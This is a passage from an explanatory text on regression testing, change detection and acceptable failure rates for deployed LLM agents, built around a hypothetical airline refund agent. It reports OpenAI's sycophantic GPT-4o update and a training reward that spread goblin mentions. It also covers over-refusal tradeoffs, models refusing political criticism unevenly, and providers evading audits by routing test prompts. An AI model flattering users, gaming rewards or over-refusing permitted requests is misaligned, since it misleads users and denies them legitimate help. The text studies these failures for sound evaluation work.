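Rerunning a full behavioural test every day would be expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to tell whether the model behind a name has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from an API with answers from a trusted copy of the model, token by token. The test checks whether answers from the two sources resemble each other as closely as answers from one source do. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it typically detected a range of alterations 77% of the time. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

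A difference from the trusted copy does not prove that the provider swapped the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that copies of one model at a reputable provider differed greatly because they ran on different serving software. The same test had less than a 20% chance of detecting smaller models whose parameters the provider had rounded to save money. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest providers choose their own temperature and system prompts, usually without documenting them. A customer who only wants to know whether a service has changed avoids part of this problem by comparing it with the same service at an earlier date.

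Some APIs return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely candidates for each token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* to monitor services at a cost of about $0.14 a year each.

1. Send the prompt "x" several times, ask for one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average the values for each token within each batch, then average the absolute differences between the batches over all the tokens.
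4. Shuffle the responses between the two batches many times and repeat the calculation. If few shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, the service has probably changed.

In laboratory tests, this method detected a change in a model after a single step of fine-tuning. The team then monitored 189 services every hour for over four months, with a stricter alarm to avoid false positives. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly.

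Only 23% of the services they tried return probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore designed a test that needs only the text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If the scores of two tokens differ by *d* and the temperature is *T*, the ratio of their probabilities is

*e*^(*d*/*T*)

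At a temperature of 1, a difference of 0.01 between two tokens' logits makes one token 1.01 times as likely as the other, which would take thousands of runs to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, the same difference makes it about 22,000 times as likely, so the model almost always picks the same token. A tiny change in the parameters can therefore turn an even split between two tokens into a single repeated answer. The same ties make output vary at temperature zero, which is a nuisance in ordinary testing, but here they make small parameter changes easier to detect.

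The team found such prompts for 78% of 131 services by trying random ones. They then monitored 53 services from an earlier list for 23 days, running each of up to five prompts three times a day. Three runs of an evenly split prompt agree by chance a quarter of the time, so they counted only changes that lasted at least four days, and found eight. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its changelog that it had replaced a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different model of 14 billion parameters.

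A fault that affects only some requests is harder to catch. According to Chauvin and colleagues, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. If the faulty servers had received requests at random, a test with 15 daily runs would have reached them only two or three times a day. A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed to be harder to evade, which takes one answer per prompt from the API and ranks it among many answers from a trusted copy of the model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by patterns in their one-token answers, such as which number they tend to give when asked for a random one.

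An alarm from any of these tests shows that something has changed, but not whether behaviour has become worse. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably only a change in how the service turned tokens into text. After an alarm, the airline would rerun its refund scenarios and compare the results with the old ones, request by request. The old version may no longer be available by then, so the airline needs to have already run each scenario on it several times. It also needs to have kept every response so that one grader can mark both sets.

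## Testing each new version for regressions

Retraining the refund agent to handle baggage claims can change many behaviours at once, and the airline has to weigh all those changes to decide whether to release the new version or keep the old one. If it writes down the rules for that decision beforehand, they will be harder to bend when a deadline is close.

### A release procedure

1. **Keep a regression suite.** It contains core cases, such as ordinary refunds and common exceptions, plus past failures. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, recommends adding each failure permanently once the developer has fixed it, and never dropping a failing case to get a release through.
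2. **Draw a fresh sample** of recent requests that nobody has used for training or debugging.
3. **Set a margin for each behaviour**, the largest worsening the airline will tolerate, before seeing any results.
4. **Run both versions** on the same scenarios, with the same grader, and calculate the change in each behaviour with its 90% interval.
5. **Apply the blocking rule.** A behaviour passes if the whole interval is below the margin and blocks the release if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the margin, the airline needs more runs. Any confirmed case of a severe failure also blocks the release.
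6. **Release gradually.** A small share of customers gets the new version first, while the airline watches the failure rate and keeps the old version ready.

The airline should repeat this testing after other changes too, not just after retraining. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a provider's new model, an edited prompt or an updated set of reference documents can each change a product's behaviour without any change to its code.

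Suppose the fresh sample has 4,000 requests and each version runs once on each.

| Behaviour | Tolerated rise | New failures | Repairs | Estimated rise (90% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a document it already has | 2 points | 90 | 40 | 1.25 points (0.8 to 1.7) | Pass |
| Denies a valid refund | 0.5 points | 24 | 20 | 0.1 points (−0.2 to 0.4) | Pass |
| Misstates the refund policy | 0.5 points | 30 | 14 | 0.4 points (0.1 to 0.7) | Run more |
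| Pays the refund to a stranger | None | 1 | 0 | – | Block |

The new version is clearly worse at remembering documents, but by less than the margin the airline chose to tolerate. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses a different three-way rule. A version fails if the worsening is both statistically significant and at least as large as the margin, and passes if there is no significant worsening and the test had enough power to find one. Any other result is inconclusive. The document requests in this table would be inconclusive because the rise is significant, even though the interval shows that it is within the margin.

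If every version may deny 0.5 percentage points more valid refunds than the one before, ten releases could add 5 points without breaking the rule, so the airline should also compare each candidate with a fixed older version. Choosing the margins is harder than applying them. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) give the example of a coding assistant that must pass 95% of its database tests, always produce valid JSON (a standard data format) and never break a security rule. They say they chose their own limits by intuition, and that how to set limits properly is still an open question.

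A suite of past failures is also biased. A request that fails 5% of the time can enter the suite after one unlucky run, and it will then pass its next test 95% of the time even if nobody has fixed it. Before adding a case, the airline should run it several times on the version that failed, to learn how often it fails.

Song requires every safety case to pass all of its three to five runs. A requirement that every run pass gets stricter as the suite grows. If an unchanged agent breaks a safety rule in 0.1% of runs, a suite of 100 cases with five runs each blocks 39% of releases, and one of 500 cases blocks 92%. These failures are real, but they are not regressions. Song also recommends enforcing safety rules with permission checks in ordinary code.

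### When repairs hide new failures

An average can hide many offsetting changes, as with GPT-3.5's answers to the medical exam. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 missed 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly. It offset most of that loss by correctly answering about 260 questions that Llama 3 had missed. Accuracy rose by 8.2 points from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, but the new version still missed 27% of the questions that the old one had answered correctly. The old versions often had low confidence in the answers that changed, so some of the correct ones were probably lucky guesses.

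Offsetting changes are most dangerous when the new failures are worse than the old ones. Song illustrates this with invented figures for an agent that approves product reviews. After a prompt edit, the agent passes 191 of 200 cases instead of 182, mostly because it sends fewer harmless reviews to a human. (Song gives the new total as 93.5%, but the counts add up to 95.5%.) However, the agent now publishes personal data in three of the 20 cases that test for it. A rule based on the average would approve this version, but a separate rule for personal data would block it.

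Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic that repairs and new failures cannot cancel. Let *g_t*(*x*) be the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the request to a human or authorising a payment. The outcome change between two versions is

*D* = Pr[*g_t*(*x*) ≠ *g_(t+1)*(*x*)]

which is the share of requests where the two versions choose different types of outcome. If 60 of 4,000 refund requests go from approval to a human and another 40 go from denial to approval, *D* is 2.5%. Abbas and colleagues treat a high value as a reason to inspect those requests, not as a failure, since some of the changes may be improvements.

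The statistic does not detect changes within one type of outcome. If the new agent approves the same refunds but pays $500 instead of $50, *D* is zero. Abbas and colleagues therefore advise measuring correctness separately. Randomness raises *D*, so the airline should first compare the old version with itself, as Kaplan did, and look for an increase above that level. *D* is defined on live requests, but developers would usually estimate it on the regression suite, where difficult cases are more common.

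Testers could save work if an easily computed signal identified the scenarios a new version was likely to break. Sheng and Lu tested several such signals, including the new model's confidence in its answer and how much its token probabilities differed from the old version's. Their tests used six benchmarks and covered five updates within model families, plus the much larger change from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the versions' probabilities helped more often on code and harder mathematics.

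Using confidence to distinguish a newly broken answer from an unbroken one worked 82–85% of the time on the 3,000-question benchmark, but only among questions that the old model had answered correctly. With all the questions included, this fell to 59–63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong. Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model in three trials. Only one trial produced a clear net gain, which was three coding problems out of 164, and they had chosen the signal for that trial after seeing the results. The models were small and answered without a separate reasoning phase, so larger ones may differ, but for now the developer has to rerun the scenarios.

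### False alarms across many behaviours

Suppose the airline tests 20 independent behaviours for any change, each at the 5% significance level. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a result counts as a change only if its p-value is at most 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% but makes real regressions easier to miss.

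Correcting for 20 tests means that each test needs 1.9 times as many scenarios to detect a given change. This follows from the formula that *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses for comparing two models. For a single test, the minimum detectable drift is 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, and the number of scenarios needed is proportional to the square of that sum, 7.8. With the correction, the 1.96 becomes 3.02 and the square becomes 14.9.

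| Behaviours tested | Chance of a false alarm without correction | Chance of detecting a given regression with correction | Scenarios needed to restore 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 1× |
| 5 | 23% | 59% | 1.5× |
| 20 | 64% | 41% | 1.9× |
| 40 | 87% | 34% | 2.1× |

With 20 behaviours and no extra scenarios, the Bonferroni correction raises the share of missed regressions from 20% to 59%. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) describes a milder correction, Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real changes. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, also milder, limits the expected share of alarms that are false, which suits a developer who only wants a list of behaviours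 to investigate.

The airline may do better still by keeping the 5% level and using new requests to retest any behaviour that raises an alarm. A behaviour that hasn't changed raises two alarms in a row only 0.25% of the time, so the chance of a confirmed false alarm across all behaviours is again about 5%. The chance of detecting a real regression rises from 41% to 64%, or to 78% if the second test is twice as large. When nothing has changed, only one behaviour in 20 needs a second test on average. For severe failures, the airline may prefer to act on the first alarm.

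The margin rule in the release procedure has the opposite problem. A new version must be shown to be within the margin for every behaviour, so adding behaviours doesn't make it easier for a bad version to pass, but it does make it harder for a good one. A good version with a 90% chance of passing on each of 20 behaviours passes all of them only 12% of the time. Raising its chance of passing all 20 to 95% takes about 2.3 times as many scenarios.

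These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, tested a release gate on logs from a business-analysis agent by randomly splitting its 1,136 users into two halves, 4,000 times. Both halves used the same version, so every alarm was false. A simple test on individual exchanges raised at least one alarm in 98% of the splits. Seven independent measures would produce at least one false alarm about 30% of the time, but a few heavy users can shift a rate by themselves. Grouping the data by user and setting new thresholds reduced the figure to 4.5%.

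They then added faults to the logs to see what the corrected gate could catch. For the gate to detect a regression 80% of the time, the failure rate had to rise by 3.2 percentage points, from 3.6% to 6.8%. For the same detection rate, the share of users repeating a request had to rise by 18.1 points. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) reports simulations with 20 to 200 test items, in which a simple gate released 29–42% of the versions that had become worse and a stricter one released 22–35%.

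### Changes that no test was looking for

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the tests before release, including those of behaviour, had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

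By Sunday 27 April, the new version clearly had a problem. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but no test in the release process measured it. The tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it partly relied on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the update's new training reward. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well in the trial. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem, which is a reason to test the final version as well as its parts. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it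 would treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

Sycophancy was a known risk, but nobody would have thought to test whether a new version mentioned goblins too often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI found this because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of creatures asked the team investigating the model's verbal habits to count them.

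The increase in use of the word "goblin" did not look alarming until GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed a larger increase. Responses in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common in those responses as in others. The cause was a training reward meant to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers mentioning goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

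The habit then spread beyond the personality for which it had been rewarded. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's own answers as training examples, which probably reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent to suppress these mentions.

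A fixed suite measures only the behaviours that someone has listed. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes the same limit in live monitoring, where adding more measures makes each one less sensitive. A broad fresh sample also contains changes in behaviours that nobody listed, and a developer can search it for them, as OpenAI does in its audits of simulated deployments. But searching takes more data than checking a known behaviour. Suppose a word goes from one in 10,000 responses to 2.75 in 10,000, the same proportional rise as "goblin". A developer who had listed the word would need about 96,000 responses from each version to detect the rise 80% of the time, while one who tested 50,000 words with a Bonferroni correction would need about 400,000.

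Human testers can notice a change without having defined it first. In both incidents, their impressions pointed to something that the measurements had missed. But OpenAI chose to write about these cases, and it doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about a harmless update. The GPT-4o testers were also more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. An impression is most useful as a starting point for a measurement. If a tester at the airline finds the new agent too eager to agree, the airline can define that behaviour, grade both versions' responses to the fresh sample, and delay the release until it has the result.

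### How a test suite wears out

Once developers use a test suite to improve a model, the suite's results become less informative about other scenarios. This happens most directly when they train the model on the test cases, so that it learns the answers to those requests instead of the general skill. A hidden suite can also become less informative if developers use its scores to choose between versions.

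Suppose the airline makes 20 versions of its agent that all fail 4% of the time, and tests each once on 400 requests. Each version should fail about 16 requests, but if the versions' results are independent, the best will typically fail about nine. The airline would pick that version and report a failure rate of 2.3%, although it would fail 4% of new requests. This underestimate grows if the airline uses each result to design the next version.

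*Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes that developers can overfit to a reused test even when they act in good faith. Past evidence about the size of this effect is fairly reassuring. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study of over a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting from ordinary reuse. When researchers built fresh versions of well-known image benchmarks, absolute scores changed but models mostly kept their ranking. One explanation is that developers mainly respond to clear improvements on the best score so far, which limits how much they learn about the hidden test.

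Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a test has many criteria, as a suite with 20 behaviours does, because a version can then be the best in many different ways. With a few criteria, the amount of test data needed for a reliable best score grows with the logarithm of the number of versions tried, so going from 100 versions to 10,000 doubles it. In the worst case with many criteria, it grows with the square root, so the same increase in versions requires ten times as much data.

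Researchers attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of existing models. When the benchmark revealed results for each task, the attacker's final model came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when it revealed only a single overall score. The attack was deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions, so it shows that repeated testing can make a benchmark misleading, but not how quickly this would happen to a test suite in an ordinary release process.

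One defence is to tell the developer only whether a version passed. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) presents a method that does this and sets its error limits to cover every possible sequence of decisions. Ten pass-or-fail decisions have only 1,024 possible sequences, far fewer than ten detailed score reports. But developers need details to fix failures, so the airline could debug with one set of forged-document cases and keep a similar set hidden for the release decision.

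The fresh sample also shows when a suite no longer measures the general problem. If the failure rate on forged documents falls from 10% to 1% in the suite but stays at 10% on new forgeries, the agent has learned the old cases but not how to spot a forgery. The old cases are still worth keeping because they show whether a past failure has returned.

### Monitoring the live failure rate

If a team checks the failure rate every day after a release and raises an alarm when the p-value falls below 5%, the overall chance of a false alarm is higher than 5%. An ordinary test limits the chance to 5% for one check at a sample size fixed in advance, and each extra check adds to it. If the airline tests each day's traffic separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. The chance is lower if the airline tests a running total each day, because successive results overlap. But *Always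 Valid Inference* (2015) points out that the chance still approaches 100% as the checks continue.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the effect in a monitoring system that rechecked a moving window of data after every new observation. The ordinary test raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams where nothing had changed.

A *sequential* or *anytime-valid* test allows a check after every run. One kind works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the old agent failed 1% of the time and the airline wants to detect a rise to 2%. It starts with a score of 1. After each graded run, it multiplies the score by how much likelier that result is at a 2% failure rate than at 1%:

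- after a failure, by 0.02 / 0.01 = 2
- after a pass, by 0.98 / 0.99 ≈ 0.99

If the true rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 / 0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair and the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality implies that the chance of such a score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The airline can therefore check the score as often as it likes and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) gives the general threshold as 1/α for a false-alarm limit of α.

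With 10 failures in 500 runs, the score is about 7, which isn't enough for an alarm. With 16 in 800, it is about 23, which is enough. The alarm comes after about 850 runs on average if the true rate has risen to 2%, and after about 130 if it has risen to 5%. The airline doesn't have to choose the sample size in advance, so it catches large regressions quickly.

The guarantee depends on the assumed starting rate. If the old agent actually failed 1.2% of the time, the score would tend to grow even without a regression, so the airline should use the highest failure rate it still considers normal. A long period without a regression also pushes the score close to zero, which delays the alarm if the agent gets worse later. Resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1 prevents this. However, it requires a higher alarm threshold, and the guarantee then limits how often false alarms occur rather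 than the chance of ever having one.

Engineers already use sequential tests for ordinary software. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes their use at Netflix for *canary releases*, in which a new version first runs on a small part of the service. Automatic rules can stop the release as soon as there is strong enough evidence of a fault, before the fault reaches everyone.

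An alarm in live use can also come from a change in the grader. If the airline's AI grader becomes stricter after an update, the measured failure rate rises even though the agent behaves as before. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of old responses with human labels and having the current grader mark some of them again at regular intervals. The agent cannot affect these responses, so any change in their marks must come from the grader. In Li's experiments, this check detected a switch to another grader model in all 60 runs. When stricter grading instructions also affected the main measurement, the check correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. In the other ten, a team relying on the result could have withdrawn a version that had not become worse.

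## Setting an acceptable failure rate

An *acceptable failure rate* is the highest rate that a developer, customer or regulator will allow for a given behaviour. Like any failure rate, it means little without a stated scenario population. The number of wrongful denials or stolen refunds the airline should tolerate depends on how much harm each failure does, who suffers it and what prevention would cost. The airline cannot find that number by measurement alone.

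### A budget of tolerable harm

The most direct method is to start from the total harm that people will accept and work back to a rate. Suppose a chat service gives a billion responses a day, and its developer will accept at most 100 serious failures a day. The limit is then one failure in 10 million responses, and even that rate amounts to 36,500 serious failures a year. If use grows to 2.5 billion responses a day, keeping to 100 failures a day requires a rate of at most one in 25 million.

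Many failures do no harm, because the user ignores a bad answer or someone catches the mistake in time. If the service gives *N* responses a day, a share *h* of failures causes harm, and the budget allows *B* harmful events a day, then

acceptable failure rate = *B* / (*N* × *h*)

If the budget of 100 refers to people harmed, and one failure in 20 harms someone, the limit rises to one in 500,000. But *h*, the share of failures that harm someone, is often the least certain number in the formula. If it is actually one in five, a model that just meets this limit will harm 400 people a day. Tests of the model can't measure *h*, because it depends on what happens after the response. The developer has to follow up real failures to estimate it, and should assume a high value until then.

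Failures also differ in severity. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that safety-critical industries usually express risk as severity multiplied by likelihood. The airline can measure severity in money, at $200 for a wrongful denial and $5,000 for a payment to a stranger. If the agent wrongly denies 0.5% of requests and pays a stranger in 30 of every 100,000, the denials cost $1.00 per request and the payments $1.50. The total of $2.50 exceeds a budget of $2.00, so the agent fails. Halving the wrongful denials or cutting the payments to 20 per 100,000 would bring it within the budget.

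This lets the airline offset one kind of failure against another, but a customer whose money went to a stranger may not accept that. Setting a separate limit for each kind of failure prevents this, but the limits together must still fit within the overall budget. If 20 kinds of serious failure share the chat service's budget of 100 a day equally, each gets five, or one in 200 million responses. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers mostly judge risks one at a time in their safety frameworks and often don't address the total.

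The weak point of a harm budget is its starting number, which is how many serious failures a day the developer will tolerate. The arithmetic is the same for 10 as for 1,000, so it can't be used to choose between them.

### Failures that arrive together

A harm budget limits the average, but two services with the same average can have very different patterns of failure. One might have about 100 independent failures a day, while another has 10,000 failures from a shared flaw on about one day in a hundred and none on other days.

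| Serious failures per day | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 100 |
| Level that 95% of days do not exceed | 117 | 0 |
| Average over the worst 5% of days | about 121 | 2,000 |
| Typical worst day of the year | about 130 | 10,000 |

Copies of an AI model tend to share flaws because they have the same parameters. If the airline's agent accepts a forged document and the fraudster posts it online, hundreds of people can use it the same day. Human clerks have different blind spots, so the same forgery would probably fool only some of them.

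*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a review of five industries, describes two measures that banks use for this problem. *Value at risk* is the loss that a bank will not exceed on, say, 95% of days (the second row of the table). *Conditional value at risk* is the average loss on the remaining days (the third row). The flawed service looks perfect by value at risk, and its flaw shows up only in conditional value at risk. A developer could set a limit for the worst days as well as for the average, though the worst-day limit is harder to check because months of logs may contain no example of such a flaw.

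How much worse harm is when it is concentrated depends partly on values. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) draw on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr distinguished *individual risk*, which today means one person's yearly chance of death, from *societal risk*, the chance of an event that kills many people. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people a year, similar to the everyday risks people accept. Applied to an AI product with a billion users, that limit would permit 100,000 deaths a year. A widely used product therefore needs limits on both individual and societal risk, because a limit that seems reasonable for each person can be intolerable for society.

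### Comparison with an earlier system or with people

A developer can avoid setting an absolute limit by requiring a new system to do no more harm than the one it replaces. European transport regulation has a similar principle, known by its French initials GAMAB ("globally at least as good"). This approach makes most sense when blocking a release would leave something worse in place. If the airline's staff wrongly deny 1% of requests and its AI agent wrongly denies 0.5%, an absolute limit of 0.1% would block the agent and leave twice as many requests wrongly denied.

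Whether a failure rate looks acceptable depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. When the baseline moves, risk can rise through steps that each look small, which is known in the literature as the "boiling frog" problem. A developer can prevent this within its own releases by also comparing each version with a fixed older one.

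A developer cannot control which safeguards its competitors use. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's updated safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This has some logic, since holding back a second dangerous system prevents less harm when the first is already available. But if every developer follows the same rule, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told Fortune that the "race to the bottom is speeding up".

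Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety standard. They argue that AI fails differently from humans and less predictably, so it belongs under the same risk frameworks as other safety-critical technology. Their argument is persuasive for the military systems they write about. The human rate is more useful for a refund desk, because a wrongful denial costs the customer the same whether a person or an AI makes it. It is a poor guide when an agent makes payments to strangers, because one flaw in the agent can let through hundreds of thefts at once.

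### Reducing risk until the cost is disproportionate

Another method, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), sets no target in advance. An operator keeps adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add.

Suppose the airline handles a million refund requests a year and pays $5,000 to a stranger in 300 of them. A second identity check would cost $200,000 a year and prevent 240 of these payments, saving $1.2 million, so the airline should add it. Having staff review every refund would cost another $2 million a year and prevent 30 of the remaining 60, saving $150,000. The review would cost 13 times what it saves, so the airline could reasonably accept 60 of these payments a year, or 6 per 100,000 requests.

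ALARP requires developers to keep reducing risk wherever this is reasonably practicable, whereas a fixed limit gives them no reason to improve after they have met it. Regulators can combine the two. In the UK nuclear industry, Ziosi and colleagues report, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Operators must justify any risk between those levels by showing that they have reduced it as far as is practicable.

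The weakness is that the answer depends on whose losses count and who estimates them. The airline's figure of $5,000 covers its own loss, but may not cover the weeks a customer spends recovering the money. A developer racing competitors could also count each week of delay as an enormous loss, which would make almost any safeguard look disproportionate. According to Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the UK's nuclear regulator has to judge each facility individually. An AI regulator could do the same only if it had enough expert staff and access to the developer's estimates.

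### Borrowing from aviation and nuclear power

Other industries already have numerical limits on failure. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. US nuclear operators must keep the risk of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the risk of a large release of radiation below one in a million. France's limit for reactor failure is ten times as strict as the American one. Public authorities back these figures, which come from industries with good safety records.

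Aviation failure limits do not transfer directly to AI because the units differ. A limit of one failure per billion responses would still allow an average of one failure a day in a system that gives a billion responses daily. The aviation figure also applies to a catastrophic failure condition of a whole aircraft, not to every error by one of its parts. A wrong answer from a chatbot is more like a faulty instrument reading, which may or may not lead to an accident.

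*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, published by the OECD, describes a discussion of these figures at the AI Action Summit. The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought together AI developers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Some participants doubted that anyone could set similar limits for the most advanced AI. The systems are new and keep changing, there is little data on past incidents, and a general-purpose model has so many uses that its risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

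That reply is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem. A reactor has one main purpose and a design engineers can analyse part by part. The doubts apply much less to a narrow AI product such as the refund agent, because the airline knows what the agent is for and can count its failures.

*Safety integrity levels*, an idea from industrial safety, fit AI better than the aviation figure does. They grade a protective system by how often it fails when a dangerous event requires it to act.

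| Level | Failures per demand | Risk reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose all the airline's payments to strangers come from fraud, and fraudsters make 10,000 attempts a year. To keep thefts to 60 a year, the agent and its checks may fail on at most 0.6% of attempts, which is level 2. This is the same limit as 6 per 100,000 requests, measured per fraud attempt instead of per request. The overall rate is better for checking the harm budget, but the rate per attempt is better for judging the agent because it does not rise when fraudsters try more often.

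### The cost of refusing too much

If the only requirement is a limit on harmful responses, a system can meet it by refusing everything. An agent that denies every refund never pays a stranger, and a chatbot that refuses every question never gives a dangerous answer. Suppose a chat service receives a billion requests a day, one in 10,000 of them dangerous, and the developer can choose between two filter settings. The loose setting blocks 95% of dangerous requests and 0.1% of legitimate ones. The strict setting blocks 99% of dangerous requests and 1% of legitimate ones.

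| Requests per day | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests answered | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 1 million | 10 million |

For each dangerous answer it prevents, the strict setting causes about 2,250 refusals of legitimate requests. That is acceptable if the answer would help someone make a biological weapon, but not if it would only be rude. A better filter can reduce both harmful answers and wrongful refusals, but with any given filter the developer has to accept more of one to get less of the other. The developer should therefore set a limit on wrongful refusals as well as on harmful answers.

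An average refusal rate can hide who is most affected by refusals. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested models on requests for political material such as flyers and poems. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that models refused 14% of requests for material critical of permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those critical of restrictive ones. A model with these rates might pass a single 25% limit on refusals, even though it refuses most often where criticism of the government is already hardest.

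Some benchmarks combine the two kinds of error into one score. xAI, the developer of Grok, reports results on BioSecBench-Refusal, which scores a model by the harmonic mean of how often it refuses dangerous biology requests and how often it helps with routine ones. For rates *a* and *b*, this is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), so a model that refuses everything scores zero. xAI says Grok 4.6 refused dangerous requests more reliably than any other leading system in the test, without doing worse on routine work. But the formula treats the two rates alike. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests and helps with 90% of routine ones scores 94%, and so does a model with those figures reversed, although the second answers ten times as many dangerous requests. Deciding whether to release a model requires both rates, and xAI also analyses the refusal rate separately.

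Medicines regulators face a similar choice. Behrens and Özcan describe how regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects, and can change their decision as data come in after release. However, a patient who takes the risk of a drug also gets the benefit. When someone misuses an AI model, the victims are often people who never used it, so user satisfaction is weaker evidence that the balance is right.

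### Limits that developers have published

xAI is the clearest example of a leading developer that published failure-rate limits. Its safety framework of December 2025 set two conditions for releasing a model (xAI (2025) calls them "risk acceptance criteria"). The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries, and its dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK had to be below 1 in 2. The same figures had appeared in the August 2025 version, which the Future of Life Institute compared with other developers' frameworks that November.

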